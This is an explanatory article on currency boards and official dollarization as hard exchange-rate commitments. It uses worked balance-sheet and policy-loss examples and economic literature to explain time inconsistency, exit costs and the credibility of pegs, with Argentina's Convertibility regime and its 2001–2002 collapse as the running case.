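# Currency boards and dollarization as hard commitments, and Argentina's collapse of 2001

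## What are currency boards and dollarization?

A currency board is a monetary authority that issues local money only against foreign reserves and exchanges it on demand for a foreign currency at a fixed rate. Official dollarization replaces the national currency with a foreign one as legal tender. The term also covers adopting currencies other than the US dollar, such as the euro or the Australian dollar. Economists call both arrangements hard pegs because a law, or the lack of a national currency, fixes the exchange rate, and changing it takes more than an ordinary policy decision. Governments have mostly turned to them after high inflation, or when introducing a new currency that people did not yet have reason to trust. Argentina's Convertibility regime, which fixed one peso to one US dollar by law from April 1991 to January 2002, was a currency board with some departures from the model.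 It ended in a freeze on bank deposits, a debt default and the forced rewriting of contracts.

### Central banks and exchange rates

In most countries, a central bank issues the currency and keeps accounts for commercial banks. The balances in those accounts, called bank reserves, and the cash in circulation make up the monetary base. The public's bank deposits are not part of it. A deposit of 100 pesos is a commercial bank's promise to pay 100 pesos in cash, and the bank will have lent out most of the money.

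The central bank enlarges the monetary base whenever it buys something, usually government bonds or foreign currency, because it pays with newly created money. When it sells, the base shrinks. A larger base makes pesos easier to borrow and lowers interest rates, while a smaller one raises them. The power to create money also lets the central bank finance a government that spends more than it collects in tax. Enoch and Gulde (1998), in *Are Currency Boards a Cure for All Monetary Problems?*, blamed this kind of lending for most of the inflations that countries have used currency boards to stop. Creating money also lets the central bank act as lender of last resort, lending to solvent banks during a run, when many depositors want their cash at once.

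An exchange rate is the price of one currency in another. Under a floating rate, the market sets that price from day to day. Under a fixed rate, the central bank announces a price, say one peso to one dollar, and keeps the market rate there by buying pesos when others want to sell and selling pesos when others want to buy. It buys pesos with dollars, so it needs a stock of dollars, called foreign reserves. *Exchange Rate Regimes* (Stone, Anderson and Veyrune 2008) illustrates the appeal of a fixed rate with a shopkeeper on a Pacific island who plans in March to import surfboards from California in July. If his country has fixed its currency to the dollar, he knows in March what the surfboards will cost him in his own currency.

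The country gives up control over its interest rates in exchange for this certainty. *Choice of Exchange Rate Arrangement* (Casiraghi, Habermeier and Harjes, 2022) describes this constraint as a trilemma: a country can have at most two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy. If a central bank fixes the peso to the dollar and then tries to hold peso interest rates below American ones, savers sell pesos for dollars, which earn more interest. The central bank must supply those dollars from its reserves, and it keeps losing reserves until it lets interest rates rise or gives up the fixed exchange rate.

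### Who can change the rate, and how fast

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) classifies its members' exchange rate arrangements partly by how firmly the authorities have committed to them. The IMF's *De Facto Classification of Exchange Rate Regimes and Monetary Policy Framework*, as of July 2006, describes a conventional peg as one with no commitment to keep the rate irrevocably. The central bank holds the currency within about one percent of a central value, which it can change but seldom does. A few officials can therefore devalue the currency, meaning deliberately cut its value, with one decision over a weekend.

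A currency board rests on a commitment written into law. The law sets the exchange rate, defines what counts as reserves and limits the powers of the institution that runs the system. It also needs to prohibit new central bank loans to the government. Officials who want to devalue must go to the legislature and argue in public for breaking the promise. The delay deters them, because anyone who hears of the debate can exchange pesos for dollars at the board before the vote. Enoch and Gulde mention that Lithuania's law was stricter in one direction, allowing the central bank to raise the currency's value on its own authority but requiring legal action to lower it.

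A country that officially dollarizes has no exchange rate to change. To get one back, it must create a new currency and persuade people to accept it. It must also build a central bank, as the Boston Fed economist Kopcke pointed out in *Currency Boards* (1999). In *The Dollarization Debate*, Berg and Borensztein (2000) describe dollarization as "permanent, or nearly so", and think this gives it most of its credibility advantage over a currency board. They also consider the permanence a drawback. The countries of the CFA franc zone in West and Central Africa had kept a firm peg to the French franc since 1948. By 1994 their export prices had been falling for years relative to import prices, and labour costs had climbed. They devalued, and their economies recovered over the next three years with little inflation. They could not have devalued if they had used French francs.

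Foreign money can also spread without any official decision to adopt it. In financial dollarization, residents hold deposits and owe debts in a foreign currency while the national currency still exists. *Basics of Dollarization* (1999), a Joint Economic Committee staff study for the US Congress, cites an IMF survey that classed 18 countries, including Argentina, as highly dollarized in 1995 because their foreign-currency deposits exceeded 30 percent of a broad measure of money. Where banks offer deposits in both currencies, the extra interest on local-currency deposits is called the currency premium, and economists interpret it as a sign that investors fear devaluation.

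### A board's balance sheet

Suppose a currency board holds 10 billion dollars, mostly in safe foreign bonds, and has issued 10 billion pesos of monetary base at one peso to the dollar. If nervous residents exchange 1 billion pesos, the board pays out 1 billion dollars and takes the pesos out of circulation. Reserves and the monetary base both fall to 9 billion, and every remaining peso is still backed by a dollar.

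An ordinary central bank with the same fixed rate can instead create 1 billion new pesos and buy government bonds with them. This returns the monetary base to 10 billion, preventing a shortage of money in the economy. Economists call this sterilization.

| Billions | Before the outflow | After it, under a board | After it, if a central bank sterilizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar reserves | 10 | 9 | 9 |
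| Government bonds in pesos | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Monetary base in pesos | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Reserves as a share of the base | 100% | 100% | 90% |

If the nervous residents come back nine more times and the central bank sterilizes each time, the bank ends up with no dollars and 10 billion pesos of bonds, while 10 billion pesos are still outstanding, and it can no longer defend the rate. Stone and colleagues note that countries in Western Europe in 1992 and in East Asia in the late 1990s ran out of reserves defending softer pegs and had to devalue. A currency board's rules prevent this. An encyclopedia entry from the Cato Institute explains that the amount of any domestic assets a board holds is frozen, so it cannot sterilize an outflow. In principle, it can redeem the entire monetary base.

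With a tenth of the base gone, banks compete for the remaining pesos and interest rates rise. Higher rates should lead some holders of dollars to bring them back, and the board issues pesos in exchange, reversing the outflow. Hong Kong's board works this way today. According to *How Does the LERS Work?*, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's explanation of its Linked Exchange Rate System, the authority stands ready to buy Hong Kong dollars from banks at 7.85 to the US dollar. Each purchase reduces the balances that banks hold with the authority, so interest rates rise and the currency moves back inside its permitted range of 7.75 to 7.85.

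Advocates of currency boards expect the rise in interest rates to be smaller than under an ordinary peg, because holders of the currency trust the guarantee. This advantage lasts only while they trust it. Kopcke observed that during the international financial crises of late 1998, the gap between interest rates in currency-board countries and rates in their reserve currencies widened significantly.

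### Adjustment without the exchange rate

If the dollars do not come back, credit stays expensive, firms sell less, and wages and prices come under pressure to fall. They now have to do the work that a change in the exchange rate would otherwise have done. The quantity that has to move is the real exchange rate, the price of a country's goods relative to foreign goods. Say that a basket of goods costs 125 pesos at home and 100 dollars abroad, with the peso at one dollar. Home goods cost a quarter more than foreign ones and exporters lose customers. The country can bring its price down to 100 dollars in either of two ways:

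- Devaluation: the peso falls to 0.80 dollars, and 125 pesos × 0.80 = 100 dollars.
- Deflation: the peso stays at 1.00 dollar, the price falls to 100 pesos, and 100 pesos × 1.00 = 100 dollars.

The relative price ends up the same. But the government can devalue in a day, while deflation requires shopkeepers, landlords and employees each to accept a fifth less in pesos without knowing whether the others will follow. Berg and Borensztein note that people strongly resist such cuts and that economies have often achieved them only through recession. A borrower whose wage has dropped by a fifth still owes as many pesos as before. Devaluation instead hurts people who earn pesos and owe dollars, since a debt of 100 dollars now takes 125 pesos to repay rather than 100. It can also fail where people already reckon in dollars or the government has little credibility, because prices may rise fast enough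 to cancel the gain.

The real exchange rate can drift upward even though the official rate never moves. When inflation at home stays above that of trading partners, home goods become overpriced and the external deficit widens. Casiraghi and colleagues treat this as an eventual threat to any fixed rate. A rise in the dollar against other currencies has a similar effect because the peso rises with it. But Hong Kong's board survived even though inflation there averaged more than twice the American rate from 1983 to the mid-1990s, according to Kopcke. He explains that fast productivity growth in an economy catching up with richer ones can raise local prices without making exports uncompetitive.

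In a dollarized country the same forces operate without a board, since dollars enter and leave directly through trade and investment. The Joint Economic Committee gives the example of Panama selling 6 billion dollars of goods and services abroad in a year and buying 7 billion. Its money supply need not shrink. If foreigners invest 2 billion dollars there in the same year and Panamanians invest nothing abroad, the country ends up with 1 billion dollars more than before. The study, which favours dollarization, also argues that a country hit by higher oil prices has to bear the loss under any regime, and that devaluation can at most soften it. This is right about the size of the loss but leaves out the added unemployment when wages are slow to fall.

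### Why full backing does not protect deposits

So far the example has left out the commercial banks. They have 50 billion pesos of deposits, of which they keep 5 billion as reserves and have lent out 45 billion. The other 5 billion of the 10 billion monetary base is cash held by the public. The public therefore has 55 billion pesos in cash and deposits and expects to be able to exchange each peso for a dollar, but the board has only 10 billion dollars, about 18 cents per peso. This is legal because the board is required to cover only the monetary base, which does not include deposits.

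Kopcke's figures for the late 1990s show the same gap in actual currency boards. He compares their reserves with the monetary base and with M2, a broader measure of money that adds checking, savings and time deposits to cash.

| Reserves as a share of | Monetary base | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 139% | 27% |
| Bulgaria | 105% | 84% |
| Estonia | 145% | 41% |
| Hong Kong | 109% | 7% |

The second share falls as a country's banking system develops. A board that persuades people to keep their savings in local banks increases the claims on the same reserves.

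If depositors withdraw the 1 billion pesos from banks and exchange it for dollars, deposits fall to 49 billion and bank reserves to 4 billion. If regulations require banks to keep a tenth of deposits in reserve, 4 billion supports only 40 billion of deposits. Unless the banks can attract fresh money, they must call in 9 billion pesos of loans, a fifth of their lending. If depositors ask for 6 billion at the start instead of 1 billion, even well-run banks do not have it, because they cannot quickly turn mortgages and factory loans into cash.

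At this point an ordinary central bank would create pesos and lend them to the banks that are still solvent, though if it also had a fixed rate to defend, people might immediately exchange those pesos for dollars. A pure currency board cannot lend this way because it would be issuing pesos without the dollars to back them. Most real boards therefore keep what Enoch and Gulde call a safety margin, holding reserves worth 100+x percent of the base so that they can lend up to x percent of it. With 12 billion dollars against 10 billion pesos, the board in the example could lend 2 billion, or 4 percent of deposits. But to have this margin, the country must start from a lower exchange rate than it would otherwise have needed, and outsiders find it harder to see whether the board is keeping its rules.

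The authorities can also lower the banks' reserve requirement. A cut from 10 percent to 8 would let the banks in the example keep all their loans after the first billion left. Argentina and Lithuania both made such cuts during banking crises, and Kopcke credits the cuts with discouraging runs. Each cut leaves the banks with smaller reserves to meet the next withdrawal, so the authorities cannot keep cutting for long.

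The problem is more severe in a dollarized country, because nobody there can create the money that depositors want. The country can arrange credit lines with foreign banks or build up an emergency fund from taxes. Berg and Borensztein doubt that credit lines help much in a crisis, because foreign banks have many ways to cut their exposure to a country in trouble. But they also think the loss of a lender of last resort should not be exaggerated, since printing money resolves only some banking crises and savers with dollar deposits have less reason to start a bank run.

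The Joint Economic Committee went further and suggested that giving up a lender of last resort might be beneficial. On its reading, countries without one had suffered system-wide banking trouble less often than others, and at lower cost to taxpayers. The dollarized countries in that record were very small economies. Panama, with 2.7 million people, was several times larger than all the other independent dollarized countries combined, and branches of large foreign banks lent to its local banks. The comparison is therefore little guide to how a country the size of Argentina would fare.

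### Seigniorage

Seigniorage is the revenue from issuing money. The Joint Economic Committee wrote that a one-dollar bill cost about 3 cents to print and bought a dollar's worth of goods, so the US government gained up to 97 cents. The gain can also be measured as yearly income, because the issuer pays no interest on banknotes but earns interest on the assets it acquires in exchange for them.

Under a currency board, the issuing country keeps this income. If the board in the example holds its 10 billion dollars in foreign bonds at 5 percent, it earns 500 million dollars a year, less its running costs and any interest it pays banks on their reserves. It may earn less than a central bank that can buy its own government's bonds, which often pay more.

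Under official dollarization, the income from issuing currency, called seigniorage, goes to the country that issues the foreign currency. The dollarizing country must first use reserves, or borrow, to buy back its own notes, and from then on it gives up the interest. Berg and Borensztein calculated that Argentina, which had about 15 billion dollars' worth of pesos in circulation, or 5 percent of yearly output, would lose about 0.7 billion dollars a year in interest, or 0.2 percent of output. It would also have given up the gain from issuing roughly 1 billion dollars of new currency each year as demand for cash grew. In November 1999 Senator Connie Mack and Representative Paul Ryan introduced a bill in the US Congress that would have returned 85 percent of the seigniorage to dollarizing countries. The Joint Economic Committee calculated that this would have reduced Argentina's yearly interest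 loss to 0.03 percent of output.

These sums are small compared with the cost of a banking crisis. Kopcke thought the most valuable thing a board preserves is the option to run an independent monetary policy later, since the country still has its own currency and the beginnings of a central bank. He added that officials tend to lose the skills this requires, because they have little occasion to practise them under a board.

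### From colonial money to the revival of the 1990s

The first currency board opened in the British colony of Mauritius in 1849, according to the Cato Institute. More than 70 economies eventually had one, most of them in the British Empire. The colonial powers liked boards because a colony could have its own money without drawing on the gold and silver that backed the colonial power's currency. In 1960 there were still 38, by Enoch and Gulde's count, but most newly independent states preferred a central bank, and economists came to regard boards as relics of empire fit only for city-states and small islands. The number fell to 20 by 1970 and to 9 by the late 1980s. Then Argentina used a board to stop hyperinflation in 1991. Estonia and Lithuania introduced boards to win trust for new currencies after leaving the Soviet Union, and Bulgaria followed in 1997 during an economic collapse. By 1998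 there were 14, and Enoch and Gulde wrote that no country had yet abandoned one because of a crisis. Argentina did so in 2002. Boards then fell out of favour again, according to *Currency Boards in Retrospect and Prospect* by Wolf, Ghosh and colleagues (2008). In April 2023, 12 economies still had a currency board and 14 used another country's money as their own, according to IMF data reprinted in the Bundesbank's *Global exchange rate arrangements and monetary policy framework* (2026).

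## Why would a government tie its own hands over money?

A government that adopts a hard peg gives up the power to devalue in a recession and most of its power to lend to banks during a run. People have reason to doubt a government that keeps both powers and promises to use them only in emergencies. Once firms and unions have agreed wages expecting low inflation, a burst of unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more. It also reduces the real value of the government's debt in its own currency. Firms and unions anticipate this and agree higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best for a government to announce is not the one it will want to carry out later, even though its goals have not changed.

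### Promises that governments want to break

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built there, but once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. Even if the government announces that it will never pay for dams, people know it will change its mind once they have moved in, so they build anyway and army engineers then put up the dams and levees. A law against building on the plain would have saved that cost.

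Patents pose the same problem. Once somebody has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let every firm copy it, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent. Governments therefore commit by law to give inventors a monopoly for some years.

The policymakers in these examples are competent and look ahead. At each date they choose the best action, given what people have already done. When they decide whether to build the dams, they take the houses as given, although the houses are there only because buyers foresaw the decision. Kydland and Prescott blamed the lack of any mechanism to make later policymakers consider how their choices affect earlier expectations. Milton Friedman had earlier argued for rules on the grounds that policymakers don't know when or how strongly policy works. Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even if policymakers know both and everyone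 agrees on the goals, as long as the public can predict policy to some extent. The background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004) mentions that the same problem arises with tax rates, which governments also choose in sequence.

Barro and Gordon, in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983, reprinted 2019), developed the argument as it applies to inflation. People who understand the policymaker's aims will not be surprised repeatedly, so inflation settles at a higher rate than anyone wants.

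### The price of discretion and the price of a rule

A small model shows when a government gains by binding itself. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. In an open economy where prices follow the exchange rate, π is also the rate of devaluation. Let y be output, measured from its normal level, and ε an unpredictable shock to output, such as a failed harvest or a fall in export prices. The shock averages zero and has variance σ². Output is above normal when inflation is higher than people expected or when the shock is favourable:

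y = π − πᵉ + ε

The government dislikes inflation, and it also dislikes output that differs from a target k:

Loss = π² + λ(y − k)²

The weight λ measures how much the government cares about output relative to inflation. The target k is above zero because taxes and other distortions keep normal output lower than the government would like, which tempts it to inflate.

People form πᵉ first, then the shock arrives, and then the government chooses π. Under discretion, meaning that it chooses afresh each time, it picks the π at which a little more inflation would do as much harm as good:

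π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) = 0, so π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε) / (1 + λ)

People know this formula, and they know that the shock is zero on average. They therefore expect πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ), which gives πᵉ = λk. Putting this back into the formula gives π = λk − λε / (1 + λ) and y = ε / (1 + λ). Inflation averages λk, and output averages zero, exactly its normal level. The government gets nothing for the inflation. But it does soften each shock, because only the fraction 1 / (1 + λ) of ε reaches output. Its average loss is

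Discretion: λ(1 + λ)k² + λσ² / (1 + λ)

Now suppose that the government has fixed π at zero in a way that everybody believes. Then πᵉ is zero as well, y equals ε, and the whole shock falls on output. The average loss is

Rule: λ(σ² + k²)

Subtracting one from the other shows that the rule is better whenever σ² is less than (1 + λ)k². With λ = 1 and k = 2, the rule is better when σ² is below 8.

| Typical size of shocks (σ) | Average loss under discretion | Average loss under the rule |
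|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 |

Economists call this the trade-off between credibility and flexibility. A country gains more from a hard peg if its governments have a strong urge to inflate (a large k), and less if it is exposed to large shocks. The gain is especially small if the country that issues the anchor currency does not share those shocks, because that country's central bank will not respond to them.

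Economists disagree about how much a binding rule helps and how much it harms. Orphanides (1999), then at the US Federal Reserve, dropped the assumption that price stability and full employment inevitably conflict, and let inflation respond slowly. He found that where discretion offers useful flexibility, a rule is best only in certain circumstances. In the small model, the extreme version of his point is to set k at zero, which removes the temptation, so discretion beats the rule for any σ² above zero. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe calculated how much the lost flexibility of a currency peg harms an economy where wages resist falling. Their median estimate is about 10 percent of lifetime consumption, and more for a country that starts with high wages, a large foreign debt or poor export prices. Estimates this high depend on how rigid the model makes wages, but they suggest that a country needs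 a serious inflation problem to justify a permanent peg.

A government might also avoid the problem by protecting its reputation. In the example with λ = 1 and k = 2, without shocks, a government that keeps its promise of zero inflation has a loss of 4 each year. If it breaks the promise while people still trust it, its best choice is inflation of 1, which cuts that year's loss to 2. The next year people expect high inflation, and the loss is 8 instead of 4. Cheating therefore lowers this year's loss by 2 and raises next year's by 4, so the government cheats only if it gives next year's loss less than half the weight of this year's. A government that expects to be out of office by then may well cheat.

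In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) found that reputation can partly replace a formal rule when the government and the public deal with each other repeatedly. Fear for its reputation can hold a government to some rules, but generally not to the ideal one. The outcome is a mixture of discretion and the ideal rule, and it is closer to discretion the more heavily the government discounts the future. A government with a record of high inflation, or little prospect of staying in power, therefore has a reason to look for a firmer commitment than a promise.

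### A promise with an exit

Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, studied an arrangement between complete government freedom over monetary policy and none. A policymaker appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the policymaker does, which lowers average inflation but leaves output less protected from shocks. The policymaker can still dismiss the central banker, but incurs a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs the benefit, so the central banker is free to keep inflation low. When an extreme shock arrives, dismissal becomes a real threat, and the central banker gives way and supports output.

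A peg with an escape clause, a provision that lets a rule be set aside at a stated cost, works in a similar way. Suppose that the government has promised zero inflation but can leave the rule by paying c. Once it knows the shock, staying costs it λ(πᵉ + k − ε)². If it leaves and chooses the best π, it reduces this loss to a fraction 1 / (1 + λ) of what it was, but adds c. With λ = 1 leaving halves the loss, so the government leaves when

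(πᵉ + k − ε)² / 2 > c

With k = 2 and c = 18, the government devalues only if πᵉ + 2 − ε exceeds 6, which happens when ε falls below πᵉ − 4. With c = 50, it devalues only if ε falls below πᵉ − 8. A very large boom can also make it leave the peg, to let the currency rise, when ε exceeds πᵉ + 8 with c = 18 or πᵉ + 12 with c = 50.

Take an economy that has no shock in eighteen years out of twenty, a slump of −10 in one year and a boom of +10 in another. These are the average losses per year, counting c as a loss in the years when the government pays it:

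| Arrangement | When the government leaves | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | There is no rule to leave | 13.0 |
| Exit cost of 18 | In the slump and in the boom | 11.0 |
| Exit cost of 50 | In the slump only | 14.0 |
| No exit possible | Never | 14.0 |

The moderate exit cost does best because it keeps expected inflation down to 0.1, compared with 2 under discretion, and still lets the government respond to the two extreme years. An exit cost of 50 does no better than an unbreakable promise, because the government does not adjust in the boom and incurs the cost of 50 when it leaves in the slump.

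The ranking also depends on who bears c. If c is only a minister's embarrassment, the rest of the country does not bear it, and the averages in the second and third rows drop to 9.2 and 11.5. If c consists of broken contracts and closed banks, the higher figures apply.

Lohmann's central banker can give way a little and stay in the job, but nobody running a currency board has the authority to devalue by a few percent in a bad year and then return to the rule. The government must either hold the rate or abandon it, which may be why governments are often reluctant to choose the hardest commitment available. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue that the penalty for breaking a commitment rises with its strength, and that this is a key reason policymakers hold back from strong ones.

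### How fear of an exit can cause one

The exit conditions contain πᵉ, so the public's expectations affect whether the government keeps the exchange rate fixed. If people expect a devaluation, they negotiate higher wages. While the rate is still fixed, those wages make firms uncompetitive and output falls. The government then finds it harder to hold the rate than if nobody had expected a devaluation.

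Suppose the shock is either +3 or −3, with equal chances, and leaving the peg adds 18 to the government's loss. If people expect the peg to hold, πᵉ is zero and the government leaves only when ε is below −4. A slump of −3 doesn't reach that threshold, so the peg holds, as people expected. Now suppose people expect the government to leave in the slump. This raises πᵉ to 1.67 and moves the threshold up to −2.33, so the government leaves when the slump comes and chooses inflation of 3.33. Because this happens half the time, inflation averages 1.67, again as people expected. The economy and the government's preferences are identical in the two cases, but the average loss is 13 in the first and 20.3 in the second.

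Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, described crises of this type, in which high unemployment makes a government vulnerable to speculators who doubt it will keep defending its currency. He thought the statistical evidence at the time seemed to suggest that such crises mattered in practice. Interest rates can play the same role as wages in the example. Jeanne, in *The Persistence of Unemployment Under a Fixed Exchange Rate Peg*, modelled a loop in which unemployment raises fears of devaluation, those fears raise interest rates, and high interest rates add to unemployment. Unemployment then lasts longer than the original shock would explain.

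One remedy is a higher exit cost. If the exit cost is 50 and πᵉ is 1.67, the government stays unless ε falls below −6.33. A slump of −3 is too small to force an exit, so people have no reason to fear one. But a higher exit cost increases the government's loss when a shock is bad enough to force it out anyway. If πᵉ is zero and ε is −9, the government leaves under either exit cost, and its loss is 78.5 with an exit cost of 18 and 110.5 with an exit cost of 50. A government that adopts a hard peg is therefore betting that such shocks are very rare.

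### Two arguments that toughness can reduce credibility

In the models so far, a higher exit cost makes the peg more believable, even if it makes the country worse off on average. Two pairs of economists questioned whether it does make the peg more believable. Masson and Drazen (1994), in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*, observed that people judge a promise by the government's circumstances as well as its character. In their model, the public does not know how tough the policymaker is. The policymaker keeps the exchange rate fixed in good times and devalues if unemployment rises too far. When the government holds the rate through a bad year, people come to see it as tougher. But if unemployment persists from one year to the next, holding the rate also leaves the government in a weaker position the next year.

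The exit condition above shows how the second effect works. Suppose that half of any shortfall in output carries over into the following year. A government with an exit cost of 18 and a trusting public holds its exchange rate through a shock of −3, so output is 3 below normal. It starts the next year 1.5 below normal, and a new shock below −2.5 would then make it leave. Without the carried-over shortfall, the shock would have to be below −4. Investors who see the rate survive the first year may reasonably become more worried about the second.

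Which effect is stronger is an empirical question. The version of *Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers* circulated by the National Bureau of Economic Research uses interest rates in the European Monetary System, an arrangement of adjustable pegs among Western European currencies, to test whether tough policy can lower later credibility, and finds support for the idea. Because these pegs were soft, the test leaves open how strong the effect would be under a currency board, where leaving does far more damage. *Policy Signaling in the Open Economy* notes that a tough defence of a currency sometimes increases speculation against it, which is hard to explain if investors learn from it only that the government is determined. They may also be learning what resources the government has left.

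Masson and Drazen's government can still choose whether to devalue, but Neut and Velasco (2003), in *Tough Policies, Incredible Policies?*, studied governments that have no choice. They made two assumptions that most earlier work had left out. First, tax revenue has a ceiling, because voters will not tolerate higher taxes or because higher rates would bring in less. Second, the cost of breaking the rule comes out of the government's budget. They cited Argentina in 2002, where the government faced rewritten contracts, a paralysed financial system and a recession that destroyed much of its revenue.

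Suppose that a government has 100 of debt to repay this year, all of it in pesos, and can raise at most 125 in taxes. Lenders expect no devaluation, so they have not asked for extra interest. A war or a recession then adds 35 to spending, and the government is 10 short. What happens next depends on the rule it has adopted and on the currency of its debt:

- If the rule allows small devaluations, it devalues enough to cut the real value of the debt by 10 percent, which covers the gap.
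- If the rule forbids any devaluation and breaking it costs the budget 20, the gap grows to 30, and the government has to cut the value of the debt by 30 percent.
- If, in addition, half of the debt is in dollars, devaluation reduces only the other 50. The same gap of 30 now takes 60 percent from the lenders who hold pesos.

Each step meant to reassure lenders has increased what some of them lose in a crisis. But the lax rule is not always better for lenders, because a lax government also devalues in years when it does not need to. Neut and Velasco compared a strict and a lax government across shocks of different sizes. After a small shock, neither is in crisis and the strict government devalues less. After a very large shock, both are in crisis and devalue equally. In the middle range, only the strict government is in crisis, because it has been relying on taxes and reaches the ceiling sooner.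 Investors average over these cases. If breaking the rule costs the budget nothing, the strict government always has the lower expected devaluation. If the cost is large, the strict government's losses of credibility in the middle range can outweigh its advantage after small shocks, making it less credible overall.

Neut and Velasco also worked through numerical cases in which policymakers differ in how much weight they put on avoiding devaluation. Society's own weight was 0.5. With a high tax ceiling and no penalty for breaking the rule, the best policymaker for society had a weight of 0.65, which fits the standard advice to appoint someone stricter than the public. With a lower ceiling and a substantial penalty, the best weight was 0.41, and any stricter policymaker raised expected devaluation. Neut and Velasco accepted that some toughening helps. They chose these numbers as illustrations,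 so the results show that toughening can backfire beyond some point, but not where that point lies for any actual country.

Neut and Velasco's result on self-fulfilling crises contradicts the remedy in the previous section. In Obstfeld's work, as they summarise it, a high enough cost of devaluing rules such crises out, because the policymaker bears the cost personally and is less willing to confirm investors' fears. In Neut and Velasco's model, the cost falls on the budget. Investors who expect devaluation demand higher interest, which brings the government closer to its tax ceiling. The government is then more likely to have to pay the cost, which requires a larger devaluation. A small cost leaves only one possible outcome, but a larger one can allow a second, worse outcome that occurs only because people expect it. Each result is valid for its own type of cost, and a hard peg involves both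 types, since a finance minister fears disgrace and a country whose banks close loses tax revenue.

Advocates of hard pegs argue that dollar debt can make a government more credible. According to Neut and Velasco, Guillermo Calvo, whose 1978 work was among the first on time inconsistency, argued for dollar or inflation-indexed debt on these grounds in 1988, and again with Pablo Guidotti in 1990. A government that owes dollars cannot reduce its debt by devaluing, so it has less reason to devalue and lenders have less to fear. This helps when a government is tempted to devalue, but not when it has run out of revenue and must default on its dollar debt if it cannot escape by devaluing.

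An advocate could also use Neut and Velasco's own budget equation. Expected devaluation raises the interest bill, so a peg that people trust lowers the bill and makes a fiscal crisis less likely. This argument is strong for a country with modest debts and room to raise taxes, but weaker for one already near its limit, where lenders start to doubt the peg and the savings on interest disappear.

De la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler (2003), in *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs*, expected many supporters of hard pegs to conclude from Argentina's failure that a currency board is too easy to leave and that a lasting peg requires official dollarization. They themselves thought that dollarizing before 2001 might have prevented the run on Argentina's banks, but would not have shortened the recession and deflation needed to bring the country's prices down.

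### Law, exit cost and physical impossibility

These disagreements reflect different ideas of what makes a promise hard to break. A government can put the promise into law, make breaking it damaging, or remove its own ability to break it.

A law, such as the one behind a currency board, mostly makes abandoning the commitment slower and more public. In the model, this is an exit cost that is large for an impatient minister and small for a determined majority. A legislature that passed the rule can repeal it, and voters can elect one that will. Neut and Velasco mention earlier work on this danger, in which the public tires of very tough policymakers and replaces them with softer ones. The option of repeal is also an advantage, because repeal can be orderly and need not do damage beyond breaking the promise.

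The cost of exiting a hard peg deters even a government that controls the legislature, because breaking the promise does damage no matter who votes for it. Much of this cost builds up without any decision by the government. When a peg looks secure, households save, firms borrow and landlords write leases in dollars, and each of these contracts adds to the harm a devaluation would do. De la Torre and colleagues argue that a hard peg's credibility increases with its exit costs, which gives a government under pressure a strong incentive to raise them further. Doing so also makes a smooth exit harder. They describe the result in Argentina as the bad outcome of a high-stakes strategy. Exit costs also don't protect a peg against a shock large enough to force the government to abandon it.

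If exit were physically impossible, which the model represents as an infinite c, the government would have no decision to make. De la Torre and colleagues compare what Argentina's reformers intended with Hernán Cortés burning his ships so that his crew could not turn back. Fear of an exit cannot feed on itself when there is no exit, but there is also no relief from the worst shocks. This is why the unbreakable promise did worse than discretion in the twenty-year example.

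Few monetary commitments bind a government completely. Official dollarization comes closest, but a dollarized government can still pay its employees and suppliers in small-denomination paper of its own, even without creating a new currency. Economists call such paper quasi-money when people use it as cash. De la Torre and colleagues warn that when a government is desperate for cash and cannot cut spending or public wages, quasi-money can undo a hard peg's legal protections more easily than the peg's designers expect.

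## How much credibility have hard pegs bought?

Countries with currency boards have had lower inflation than countries with ordinary pegs. Ghosh, Gulde and Wolf (1998), in *Currency Boards: The Ultimate Fix?*, compared the two groups using data on all IMF member countries over more than 25 years. According to Enoch and Gulde's summary of the results, a currency board lowered annual inflation by about 3.5 percentage points. The study also found that output grew faster under boards, which surprised its authors.

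### Confidence and discipline

Low inflation doesn't by itself show that people trust a government, because a distrusted government can also lower inflation by printing less money. Economists therefore split the inflation gap in two. Prices rise when the money supply grows faster than the amount of money people want to hold, measured by what it can buy. As an approximation:

inflation = growth of the money supply − growth of real money demand

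A board can lower inflation through the first term by restricting the supply of money, which is called the discipline effect. It can also work through the second term, because people who trust a currency are willing to hold more of it. This is the confidence or credibility effect. The figures below are invented to show the difference:

| Percent a year | Ordinary peg | Board with confidence effect only | Board with both effects |
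|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of money supply | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Growth of real money demand | 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Inflation | 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Enoch and Gulde attributed the entire 3.5-point difference in inflation to confidence. Two years later, Ghosh, Gulde and Wolf (2000), in *Currency Boards: More than a Quick Fix?*, attributed the lower inflation to both discipline and confidence, because money supply grew more slowly under currency boards and money demand grew faster.

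Money demand can also grow fast because people hold as little local money as they can during a hyperinflation and rebuild their balances once it ends. This lowers inflation for some years under any policy that stops the hyperinflation, whether or not people trust a currency board more than they would have trusted another policy. Argentina and Bulgaria both introduced boards in these circumstances, and by 1998 Bulgaria's was only a year old.

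### Which countries choose a board

Comparing inflation in countries with and without currency boards can misstate the boards' effect, because the two groups differ in other ways that affect inflation. Economists call this a selection problem. A government that passes a currency board law may already have decided to stop printing money. Inflation would then have been lower under another regime too, and the comparison overstates the board's effect. The comparison can also understate the effect, since some countries turn to boards because their inflation is unusually hard to stop.

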